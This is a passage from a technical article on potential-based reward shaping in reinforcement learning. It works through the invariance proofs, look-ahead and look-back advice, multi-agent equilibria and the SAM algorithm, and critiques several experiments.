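$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots$$

Each state in the middle of the path appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

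$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, designers can remove the term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the learner started. The advice therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best without the advice is still best with it.

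For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Apart from the effect of discounting, the program would then lose as much reward for moving away from the goal as it would gain for moving the same distance closer. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals, and found that these can substantially reduce learning time.

### Why other bonuses can fail

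The result also holds in the other direction. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designers know more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too, since it leaves the ranking of policies as it was.)

A small example shows how such a failure arises. Suppose a learner can go from state $s_1$ straight to the end of the episode, $s_{\text{end}}$, or get there by way of $s_2$. If the shaping reward comes from a potential that is zero at the end, both routes earn the same total advice, $-\Phi(s_1)$. If it does not come from a potential, then for some pair of states the totals differ by an amount

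$$\Delta = F(s_1, s_2) + \gamma F(s_2, s_{\text{end}}) - F(s_1, s_{\text{end}}).$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 5, as it would be for a plain bonus of 5 for visiting $s_2$, and the environment reward is 2.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better by 2.5 under the environment reward alone, but adding the bonus makes the detour better by 2.5. The same construction works for any nonzero $\Delta$, with the signs reversed if $\Delta$ is negative.

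The environment reward in this example was chosen to expose the fault. If the direct route had given a reward of 100, the bonus of 5 would have done no damage. The theorem therefore means that a bonus outside the potential form will fail in some environment, though not necessarily in the designers' own. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. Designers rarely know their environment well enough to check a bonus against this characterisation, so the potential form is attractive because it needs no such check.

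### Advice as a starting belief

If the advice leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by changing how the learner gets there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what it changes for learners that keep a table of values. One such method, Q-learning, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step it adjusts the entry for the action just taken:

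$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $F$ is zero if there is no shaping.

Compare two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the advice $F$. The other receives no advice, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for state $s$. Suppose both go through the same first step. For the advised learner, the expression in square brackets comes to

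$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + 0 - 0.$$

For the other learner it comes to

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

because the potentials are already in its table. The two adjustments are identical, and by repeating the argument Wiewiora shows that they remain identical at every later step. The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions in the same order. They also behave in the same way if they choose the top-ranked action, if they occasionally pick one at random, or if they choose with probabilities that depend on the differences between values.

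The advice therefore works like a starting belief about which states are promising, which experience gradually overwrites. A good potential guides a single learner in the right direction early on, but a bad one slows learning because the learner has to visit the overrated states before it can correct their values. With enough exploration, a single Q-learner should still eventually find the best policy.

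In large environments, engineers usually replace the table with a neural network, and it is not obvious how to set a network's starting values. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) treats this difficulty as a practical reason to supply the same knowledge through the reward.

### Advice about actions

A potential that depends on the state alone can favour one action over another only if the two lead to different states. In the Climb Game, each agent makes a single choice and the game ends. Every joint action leads from the same starting state to a final state with zero potential, so the advice changes all nine payoffs by the same amount and favours none of them.

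In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on the action as well. They proposed two versions. Look-ahead advice uses the potential of the learner's next action:

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t, a_t).$$

The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which depends on the first action the learner chooses. The advice lowers the learned value of each action by that action's potential, which penalises the actions the designers recommend. To correct for this, the program has to add the potential back when it compares actions, and choose the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

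The Climb Game shows why this correction matters. Suppose each agent's potential is 11 for playing A and zero for B and C, and all learned values start at zero. With the correction, A scores $0 + 11$, so both agents play it. They earn 11 and the advice subtracts 11, so the learned value of A stays at zero, its correct value. The agents therefore start at the best outcome, and they stay there as long as neither explores B and C so often that its partner cannot rely on it to play A. Without the correction, both playing A is worth only $11 - 11 = 0$ to the agents, so the best outcome becomes both playing B, which still pays 7.

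Look-back advice uses the potential of the previous action instead:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The learner receives a bonus as soon as it takes a recommended action, and the bonus is deducted on the next step. From step $t$ onwards, the advice adds up to $-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The learner has already taken action $a_{t-1}$, so this sum does not affect the ranking of the actions now available, and the learner can choose between them without correcting for the advice. The last action of an episode has no next step, so its bonus must be deducted when the episode ends.

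This argument applies to complete returns. A learner that updates its values one step at a time averages over all the actions that could have led to the current state, so it may subtract the average bonus for those actions instead of the bonus given for the action actually taken. The bonuses then cancel only approximately, unless the previous action can be identified from the state.

Look-ahead advice is exact for a learner that picks actions by comparing values. Actors like those MAPPO trains don't compare values, so there is no obvious place to add the potential back. This matters for SAM, an algorithm that combines shaping advice with a centralised critic.

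### Conditions on the discount, the ending and the timing

The guarantee depends on exact cancellation, and small programming decisions can break it. Devlin and Kudenko stress that the $\gamma$ in the advice must be the same as the one the learner uses. If a programmer leaves it out, the advice becomes the plain change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the landmark example, a robot would then gain 10 points for covering a landmark and lose 10 for leaving it. The loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9.5, so each visit yields a net gain of 0.5. A robot that stepped on and off for ever would collect a discounted total of about 5.1 points, gaining reward from a repeated loop as in the bicycle example, but on a smaller scale.

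The potential must also be zero when an episode ends. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) includes this requirement in its definition of the advice. The requirement is easy to overlook because simulators often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agents are.

Suppose the landmark task stops after 25 steps and the program makes no correction. The advice then adds $\gamma^{25}\Phi(s_{25}) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return, and since $0.95^{25} \approx 0.277$, about 28% of the final potential remains in the return. At 10 points per landmark, this adds 8.3 points if the team covers all three landmarks at the cut-off and 5.5 if it covers two. The third landmark is therefore worth 2.8 points more than the designers intended, but only if it is covered at the cut-off. If a collision carries a 1-point penalty,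 one at step 20 reduces the return by $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the extra 2.8 points would offset nearly eight such collisions. The agents therefore have an incentive to rush for uncovered landmarks just before time runs out, even though the environment reward may not justify the risk.

The remainder is larger in shorter episodes. After ten steps it is about 60% of the final potential. If agents can end an episode early, for instance by crashing, their best strategy may be to end it in a high-potential state.

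Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem. The last step then earns $-\Phi(s_{24})$, which cancels what the team has built up. If an episode stops only because of a time limit, the program can instead treat the task as continuing and add the critic's discounted estimate of the last state's value. With advice in place, an accurate estimate is $\Phi(s_{25})$ lower than the state's value without advice, so adding it removes the remainder.

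Timing becomes important when the potentials themselves change during training, as they do when a program learns them or builds them from counterfactual estimates of each agent's contribution. The sum still telescopes if the program uses, for each state, the potential that applied when the agent arrived there:

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

Suppose a state has a potential of 4 when a robot enters it, and the program raises this to 6 before the robot leaves. The robot received credit for 4 on the way in, so the program should deduct 4 on the way out. If it looks up the current potential and deducts 6, the robot loses 2 points for having passed through a state that the designers now consider more promising than before. Over an episode these errors add

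$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\Phi_t(s_t) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_t)\big]$$

to the return. This quantity depends on the path, so it can change which policy is best. Even with correct timing, changing potentials are no longer equivalent to a set of starting values, because nobody could have entered the later changes in the table at the start.

### From one learner to a team

For a team, the theory concerns the Nash equilibria rather than a single best policy. Devlin and Kudenko knew of two earlier studies that applied potential-based advice to teams, neither of which addressed whether the single-agent proofs still held. They published a proof for teams in 2011. Lu and colleagues had a similar result in an article already under review at the time.

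The proof considers one agent at a time. Fix the policies of all agents except agent $i$. Each policy that agent $i$ might adopt then leads to some sequence of states, and by the telescoping sum its shaped return is

$$U_{i,\Phi} = U_i - \Phi_i(s_0),$$

where $U_i$ is its return without advice. Every policy open to agent $i$ loses the same amount. If changing its policy would not have helped before, it will not help now, and if it would have helped, it still will. The same holds for every other agent, so the Nash equilibria with and without the advice are the same.

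The argument still holds if only some agents receive advice, or if they receive different advice. Lu and colleagues give each agent $i$ its own potential $\Phi_i$. One robot's potential might favour the left landmark while another's favours the right. The robots then optimise different rewards, but the equilibria are still those of the original task.

Lu and colleagues also proved the converse. If the shaping reward does not have the potential form, some environment rules and rewards may give the shaped game an equilibrium that the original game does not have. Devlin and Kudenko proved only that the potential form is sufficient, but they also extended Wiewiora's result to teams. Replacing an advised Q-learner with one that starts from the corresponding values does not change the actions its partners observe, so the whole team learns in the same way.

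These proofs assume that agents see the full state, which robots with limited sensors do not. Devlin and Kudenko argue that the same reasoning works with potentials based on observations. The telescoping sum supports their argument because it needs only one number per time step, so a potential based on an agent's whole history would work equally well. Designers can also compute the potential from the true state, because only the training program needs access to that state. The advice then lowers each agent's expected return by the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence.

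Devlin and Kudenko expected a similar guarantee for potentials that depend on actions, but did not prove it. They cited supporting experiments with RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated soccer task in which one team tries to keep the ball.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A single learner that explores enough should eventually find the best policy whether or not its advice is good, but a team has no such guarantee. Each agent's early choices determine what its partners experience, and their responses determine what it experiences. Advice changes those early choices, so it can lead the team to a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite a study by Babes and colleagues of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In that study, a learner with advice led a partner without advice to an outcome with a higher average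 reward.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect with a version of Boutilier's coordination game. Two agents each choose between actions *a* and *b*. In the starting state, only agent 1's choice matters. If agent 1 chooses *b*, the agents follow a safe path and receive 9 whatever they do next. If it chooses *a*, they enter a coordination state, where they receive 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Matching therefore earns only 1 point more than the safe path, while a mismatch earns 19 points less.

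All agents used Q-learning with a discount factor of 1 and some random exploration. One set received no advice. Another received advice from a good heuristic, with potentials of 5 for the starting state, 10 for the coordination state and 15 for the state that follows a match. A third used a bad heuristic, which gave the 15 to the state that follows a mismatch instead. All other states had a potential of zero. Devlin and Kudenko also trained agents with bonuses that were not potential-based, giving 5, 10 and 30 for entering the starting, coordination and mismatch states respectively.

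The table shows the total reward for each path, assuming the potential falls to zero when an episode ends. It excludes the bonus of 5 that every path earns for entering the starting state.

| Path | Environment reward | Total with good advice | Total with bad advice | Total with non-potential bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 + 5 + 5 − 15 = 5 | 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Mismatch | −10 | −10 + 5 − 10 = −15 | −10 + 5 + 5 − 15 = −15 | −10 + 10 + 30 = 30 |
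| Safe path | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 |

Good and bad advice both lower every path's total reward by 5, the potential of the starting state, and differ only in when the agents receive the rewards. The other bonuses give the worst path the highest total.

Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without advice, the agents settled on matching 72% of the time. With good advice they did so 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than agents without advice ever became. With bad advice the figure fell rapidly to 0%, and the agents took the safe path instead. They did not learn to mismatch, as the agents with non-potential bonuses did, even though mismatching had the highest potential.

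The bad advice also made learning faster. Those agents settled on the safe path after about 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without advice took 29,000 to settle. Fast convergence is therefore a poor sign of good advice in a team. The agents with bad advice presumably tried mismatching early, because mismatching had a high starting value, and learned that the coordination state led to heavy losses. Agent 1 then avoided that state, which left the pair few chances to discover that matching gives a reward of 10.

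Devlin and Kudenko count the safe path as one of the game's three equilibria, along with matching on *a* and matching on *b*, but it is an equilibrium only if agent 2 is hard enough to predict in the coordination state. If agent 2 would always choose *a* there, agent 1 could enter the state, also choose *a* and earn 10 instead of the 9 from the safe path. If agent 2 chooses its more likely action with probability $p$, agent 1 can expect $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ from matching that action, which exceeds 9 once $p$ passes 95%. The agents can therefore stay on the safe path after it stops being an equilibrium, because agent 1 has stopped checking what agent 2 would do.

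The game is small, with six states and two actions per agent, and Devlin and Kudenko designed the heuristics to be clearly good or clearly bad. The frequencies are therefore weak evidence of how often advice would help in a realistic task, where a potential is likely to be right about some states and wrong about others. They do show that advice can move a team from one equilibrium to another in every run without changing which equilibria the game has.

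### What the guarantee means for predictability

The guarantee makes it easier to predict how a team might behave. Someone who knows the environment reward can, in principle, work out its equilibria before training, and the list stays valid whatever potential the designers choose. With other bonuses, the designers have to redo the list every time they change the bonus, and it may include unwanted outcomes like the mismatch.

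This helps less when the list is longer. The coordination game has three equilibria, while the landmark task has six good pairings with three robots and more than 3.6 million with ten. An observer who knows only that the robots will adopt one of these pairings cannot predict where any particular robot will go.

Designers could try to make every training run end with the same pairing by giving each robot a potential that favours a particular landmark. The coordination game suggests that this can work, since both good and bad advice gave more consistent results than no advice. Without advice, an observer who always predicted matching would have been right 72% of the time. With advice, the observer could have been right every time by predicting matching when the advice was good and the safe path when it was bad. But that forecast cannot be derived from the theorem and relies on experience with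 the particular potential and learning algorithm.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko say that this depends on the learning algorithm and lies outside their proof, and they warn that training may not converge with unsuitable advice and limited observations. In the Climb Game, the agents that Lyu and colleagues trained settled on both playing C, which is not an equilibrium. If a team does reach an equilibrium, potential-based advice ensures that it is one the environment reward already allowed, but does not determine which one. Some of these equilibria may be unsafe. If the environment reward does not penalise a team for dragging its load against an obstacle, a low potential near the obstacle may keep the agents away early in training, but any equilibrium in which they scrape past it will remain.

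## Shaping advice combined with a centralised critic

Potential-based advice about joint actions requires a training program with access to every agent's actions, as does a centralised critic. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined such advice with a centralised critic in an algorithm called SAM. They claim that the advice speeds up learning without distracting agents from the task. Their 2022 paper, *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to single agents and described the experiments in more detail.

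### One training step of SAM

Each agent $i$ has its own policy, centralised critic $V_i$ and potential $\Phi_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $s$ contains all agents' observations and $\mathbf{a}$ contains all their actions. The designers write the potentials before training and leave them unchanged. With look-ahead advice, a step in the landmark task goes as follows.

1. Each robot chooses an action from its own observation.
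2. The simulator carries out the joint action and returns the new observations $s'$ and a reward $r_i$ for each robot.
3. The program calculates each robot's advice from the present and next joint actions, $F_i = \gamma\Phi_i(s', \mathbf{a}') - \Phi_i(s, \mathbf{a})$.
4. It calculates the temporal-difference error, $\delta_i = r_i + F_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$, which serves as the advantage under the shaped reward. If the episode has ended, $V_i(s')$ is zero.
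5. It adds the potential back, $\tilde\delta_i = \delta_i + \Phi_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, and changes the robot's policy in proportion to $\tilde\delta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$.
6. It corrects the critic using $\delta_i$, without adding the potential back.

(The printed algorithm has a minus sign in the last step, which would push the critic's estimate away from its target. An equation earlier in the same paper has the opposite sign, so this is presumably a misprint.)

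Suppose early in training the critic returns 0 everywhere and the robots have earned no reward. If the potential is 4 for the current joint action and 5 for the next, and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the advice is $0.95 \times 5 - 4 = 0.75$. The critic learns from an error of 0.75 and the actor from 4.75.

Step 5 applies to the actor the correction that look-ahead advice always needs. If $Q_i$ is the value under the environment reward and $Q_i^F$ the value under the shaped reward, then

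$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_i^F(s, \mathbf{a}) + \Phi_i(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

But a complete correction can make the advice useless. Xiao and colleagues show this for REINFORCE, an older method that updates the policy from complete returns at the end of each episode. If the program removes everything the advice added to those returns, training is the same as it would be without advice. SAM instead uses a critic's estimates of future reward, which take time to reflect the advice. Until they do, the advice can influence the policy.

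SAM can also use look-back advice, in which case the actor uses $\delta_i$ without any correction.

### What the proof covers

The proof requires the critic to learn faster than the actor. Both step sizes must shrink during training, and the actor's must become negligible compared with the critic's. Step sizes of $1/t$ for the actor and $1/t^{0.6}$ for the critic would qualify. The critic can then settle while the policies barely change, which lets Xiao and colleagues analyse the two separately. Their single-agent gridworld experiment did not follow this rule, since it used constant rates of 0.2 for the actor and 0.001 for the critic.

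They also assume that the training program knows all agents' actions at every step, which is easy in a simulator but would require communication between real robots. Each critic must be a linear function of fixed features of the state. Rewards, temporal-difference errors and policy parameters must stay bounded, and the agents' policies must keep every state reachable from every other.

Under these assumptions, Proposition 4.6 bounds the gradient of agent $i$'s expected return $J_i$ in the original game, at the parameters $\theta^*$ where training settles:

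$$\|\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta^*)\| \le C_i(\theta^*)\, \mathcal{E}_i(\theta^*).$$

$C_i$ is an upper bound on the typical size of $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i$, and $\mathcal{E}_i$ is an upper bound on $(1+\gamma)$ times the critic's typical error. If the critic's typical error is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95 and $C_i$ is 2, the size of the gradient is at most 1.95, and it is zero if the critic is perfect.

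A zero gradient means that small changes to one agent's policy bring no immediate improvement in the environment reward. It does not mean that the team performs well. Two agents that always play C in the Climb Game satisfy the bound, although they earn 5 instead of 11, and so could a team that always scrapes its load along an obstacle. The 2022 paper points out that convergence here means that rewards have reached a steady state, which is different from reaching a Nash equilibrium. (There is also a gap in the proof. Training could come to rest at the edge of the permitted region, with the gradient pointing outwards, and the proof treats the gradient there as if it had vanished.)

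The proof covers linear critics, stochastic policies and fresh data, but Xiao and colleagues tested their advice with MADDPG, which uses neural-network critics, deterministic policies and stored past steps. The proof also relies on the look-ahead equation for $Q_i$, whereas the experiments with action-dependent potentials used look-back advice, so none of the experiments tests the look-ahead correction in step 5. The stored steps did not include the next joint action that look-ahead advice requires, and Xiao and colleagues warn that noisy estimates of it can make rewards oscillate.

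### The Particle World experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested SAM on three tasks from Particle World, the simulator in which Lowe and colleagues introduced the landmark task. They made the rewards sparse, so agents received a nonzero reward only when they reached a landmark, caught the prey or collided. In the table, $d_j$ is agent $j$'s distance to its target, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $M$ are constants that differ between tasks.

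| Task | Environment reward | Uniform potential | Extra term in the non-uniform potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Reward for reaching landmarks, penalty for collisions | $\alpha \exp(-\beta \sum_j d_j)$ | $-M$ times the angle between the agent's action and the direction of its landmark |
| Physical deception | Reward if an agent reaches the secret target, penalty if the adversary does | $\alpha \exp(-\beta \sum_j d_j)$ | As above |
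| Predator-prey | Reward when a predator touches the faster prey | $\alpha \exp(-\beta \sum_j d_j)$, with distances to the prey | $-M$ times the sum of the predators' angles to the prey |

SAM-Uniform gives the same potential to every action in a state. SAM-NonUniform also favours movement in the right direction. None of the potentials accounts for collisions between teammates, so in cooperative navigation the agents can learn to avoid each other only from the environment reward.

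The exponential form mattered. Xiao and colleagues also tried linear potentials, which change in proportion to distance, and these did not work. They note that a linear potential gives the same reward for a step towards the target from 100 steps away as from 50. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, reducing the total distance from 3 to 2 raises the exponential potential by 0.09, while reducing it from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.63. The exponential potential also makes each robot's advice depend on its partners' progress. A robot that moves the last unit to its landmark raises the potential by 0.63 if its partners have already arrived, but only by 0.09 if they still have 2 units to go. The theory of potential-based advice guarantees the same equilibria for both forms, so the designers could not have used it to predict which would work.

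The baselines were MADDPG on the sparse reward alone and IRCR, which adds up an episode's reward and spreads it evenly over all the steps. Xiao and colleagues report the results as learning curves and, in the 2022 version, as bars rescaled from 0 to 1. SAM-NonUniform had the highest average score over the last 1,000 episodes, and SAM-Uniform also did well. In cooperative navigation, agents trained on the sparse reward failed to cover even some of the landmarks, while agents with advice learned to cover them all. IRCR did worst in all three tasks, perhaps because spreading the reward evenly hides when a collision or arrival happened.

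In predator-prey, SAM performed comparably to MADDPG, according to the 2022 version. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this task may have a single equilibrium that agents reach without help. In physical deception, rewards oscillated much less during training with SAM than without it.

The steadier rewards suggest more stable training, but they are weak evidence of how reliable the finished policies are. Xiao and colleagues did not report collisions separately from the score, so a team that covered more landmarks while colliding more often could still have scored higher. They also did not pair agents from different training runs.

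The single-agent experiments give clearer numbers. In one, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. Without advice, the car reached the goal in one of ten runs. A potential based on its position raised this to two, and one that rewarded pushing in the direction of travel raised it to all ten. The position-based potential discouraged the car from backing away from the goal, which it has to do to gain speed.

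### Anchoring

In cooperative navigation and physical deception, Xiao and colleagues assigned each agent a landmark, which they call anchoring, and used distances to these landmarks in the potential. They say that without anchoring, agents may be drawn towards different landmarks at different times.

Deciding which agent goes to which landmark is the main coordination problem in the original landmark task, and anchoring solves it for the agents. Six agents can be paired with six landmarks in 720 ways, and the designers pick one before training begins. SAM-NonUniform's advantage in cooperative navigation was largest with six agents, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from assigning the landmarks in advance.

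The experiments cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the assignment, because the MADDPG baseline received neither. A fairer baseline would reward each robot only for reaching its assigned landmark and give it no other guidance. If SAM still did better, the improvement would be due to the potentials themselves.

Anchoring could make a team more predictable, since an observer who knows the assignment can guess where each robot will go, but it may not make the team safer. Xiao and colleagues assign landmarks by the order in which the program lists the agents and landmarks, while the starting positions are random. Suppose two landmarks lie 10 metres apart, and each robot starts 1 metre from the landmark assigned to its partner. Each robot has to travel 9 metres and pass the other. If they swapped landmarks, each would travel only 1 metre and they would stay well apart. The environment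 reward still allows the swap, and potential-based advice cannot remove it from the equilibria, but the advice steers the robots away from it early in training.

### Why neither aid changes the average update

Lyu and colleagues proved that accurate centralised and decentralised critics produce the same expected policy gradient. Potential-based advice has a similar property. From any step $t$ onwards, a potential that depends only on the state changes the return from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The subtracted amount is the same whichever action the agent takes in that state, so on average it has no effect on the update:

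$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_t)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i; h_i)\big] = 0.$$

This follows because action probabilities always add up to 1, so a constant push towards each action cancels out. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for single agents and adds that the advice can make individual updates more variable.

Shaping advice can raise or lower the variance of the policy updates. Suppose an agent chooses left or right with equal probability, the return is 10 either way, and the gradient terms are +1 and −1. Without advice or a critic, the updates are +10 or −10, with mean zero and variance 100. A potential of 10 cancels the return, so every update is zero. A potential of −10 doubles the updates and raises the variance to 400.

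For potentials that depend on actions, SAM's look-ahead correction restores the original action values. Putting this together with the result on critics gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i^F + \Phi_i)\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\big],$$

where $\bar Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ is the value that an accurate decentralised critic would assign under the environment reward. With accurate critics and correctly calculated advice, SAM therefore gives each agent the same average update as independent training with no advice at all. (MADDPG's actors follow the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes. Subtracting a state potential leaves that slope unchanged, so this advice makes no difference to them either once the critic is accurate.)

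Any improvement must come from something the equation leaves out, and the most obvious candidate is the critic's inaccuracy early in training. Suppose the critic returns 0 everywhere and no robot has yet reached a landmark. Without advice, every temporal-difference error is zero and the policies do not change. With advice from a state potential, the error is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is positive when the robots make enough progress. As the critic learns, its estimates approach $V(s) - \Phi(s)$ and the advice drops out:

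$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The advice therefore affects the average update only while the critic is wrong. During that time, it can also change which situations the agents explore, and so what the critic learns next. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) similarly notes that, for walking robots, the advice leaves policy gradients unchanged in theory but affects learning in practice through approximate value estimates and exploration.

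A centralised critic may make the advice more effective. SAM's potentials depend on the positions of all the robots, so one robot's advice changes when a partner moves. A centralised critic receives those positions and can learn to account for the change. A decentralised critic could not distinguish the change from random variation in the reward whenever the partner was out of view, which would make the updates noisier. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because Xiao and colleagues did not test their advice with decentralised critics.

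The look-ahead correction also adds some noise. If the critic is accurate, the number that scales the actor's update is, on average, the true advantage plus the average potential in the current state. This average potential is the same for all of an agent's actions, so it cancels in the long run, but a large potential would make individual updates more erratic.

### A test on the Climb Game

In the Climb Game, there is no later step through which the advice could act. Suppose each agent again has a potential of 11 for playing A and zero for B and C. Look-ahead advice subtracts 11 from agent 1's reward whenever it plays A, and SAM's correction adds 11 back before the actor learns from it. The advice therefore cancels out of agent 1's average update, however accurate or inaccurate the critic is.

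The table shows the average reward that agent 1's actor would learn from if both agents chose at random, before the program subtracts the critic's estimate.

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Look-ahead, uncorrected | −17.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Look-ahead, corrected | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Look-back, bonus deducted at the end | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
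| Look-back, bonus not deducted | 4.67 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Under both correct versions, training still pushes agent 1 towards C. A Q-learner with the same potential starts by playing A, but SAM's actors do not compare values, so the potential does not influence their choice.

Only the last version makes A the most attractive action, and it does so by changing the reward. The printed SAM algorithm sets the potential before the first action to zero but never deducts the bonus for the final action, so it would behave like that last version in the Climb Game. The result is good only because the designers chose a good potential. With an undeducted bonus of 12 for C, both agents choosing A would no longer be an equilibrium, since either could gain by switching to C. Xiao and colleagues' theory assumes tasks that never end, so no final bonus arises.

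Look-back advice can also fail in longer tasks. Suppose an agent chooses between actions $x$ and $y$, which lead to the same next state. The environment gives a reward of 1 for $y$ and 0 for $x$, but the designers mistakenly give $x$ a potential of 4 and $y$ a potential of 0. With no discounting, the agent receives 4 for choosing $x$ and loses it on the next step. SAM's critic receives only the next state, which is the same for both actions, so it predicts the average deduction. If the agent has been choosing each action half the time, that average is 2. The actor then learns from $4 - 2 = 2$ for $x$ and $1 - 2 = -1$ for $y$. Whatever the average deduction, $x$ stays 3 points ahead, so the agent learns the worse action.

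The 2022 paper proves that subtracting the previous action's bonus has no effect on the average update. The proof is correct, but it does not guarantee that the current action's bonus will cancel later. In Particle World, the robots' velocities probably reveal only part of the previous action. Some of SAM-NonUniform's advantage may therefore have come from bonuses that never fully cancelled. The agents would then have been optimising a somewhat different task, though with sensible potentials this may have done no harm.

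### Later experiments

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without a hand-made potential, which is close to the comparison missing from the SAM experiments. Up to 32 agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles on 30% of its squares. The environment assigned each agent a destination, and a new one on arrival, so the potential did not have to divide targets among the agents as anchoring does. The potential used the Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed if nothing is in the way. In the harder settings, with many agents and delayed rewards, a learned shaping reward did better than both this potential and no shaping, across ten training runs per setting.

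A potential that ignores walls may simply be poor advice on such a map. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) compared two potentials in a task where a single agent with a limited view had to cross a grid containing lava. A potential calculated by breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route around obstacles, made learning faster. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit, although neither potential changes the best policy.

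*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* also trained MAPPO and an ordinary IPPO on the landmark task with the same hand-written bonuses, which were not potential-based. Agents received 0.5 for each covered landmark and an extra reward for being close to one. Over three runs each, MAPPO averaged a reward of 1.92 and IPPO −23.19, yet MAPPO covered an average of only 0.27 of the three landmarks and IPPO covered 0.96. The environment reward consists entirely of penalties, so MAPPO's positive score must include the bonuses. The higher score shows that MAPPO collected more of the shaped reward, which is weak evidence that it did the task better, although the paper suggests that MAPPO's agents had learned a subtler way to position themselves.

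Newer methods rely more on the potential to coordinate the agents. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) builds potentials for a foraging task from named components, such as how well the agents have spread out and how they have divided the targets, and changes the weights of these components during training. Before adopting a later change, it tests the new weights against a copy of the training run that keeps the old ones. *MARS-RA* (2026) turns estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials that change over time, and sets them to zero at the end of an episode.

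*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as open problems what designers can guarantee when a potential includes learned roles, and how to shape rewards for teams whose membership changes. Fixed roles raise a similar difficulty when a team loses a member. If the robot anchored to the left landmark breaks down after deployment, its partners will have had little practice covering that landmark.

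## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution, and learning the shaping reward

Potential-based advice points agents towards promising states, but the environment reward still goes to the whole team, whoever earned it. In a team of a hundred, one agent's choice barely changes the total. A difference reward pays each agent only for the difference it makes:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $z$ describes the situation of all the agents, $G$ is the team's score, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$'s contribution.

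Suppose two robots collide in the landmark task and the team loses 1 point. Removing either robot would have prevented the collision, so each one's difference reward includes a penalty of 1. The third robot, on the far side of the plane, gets no penalty. Under the shared reward, all three would have become less likely to repeat what they had just done.

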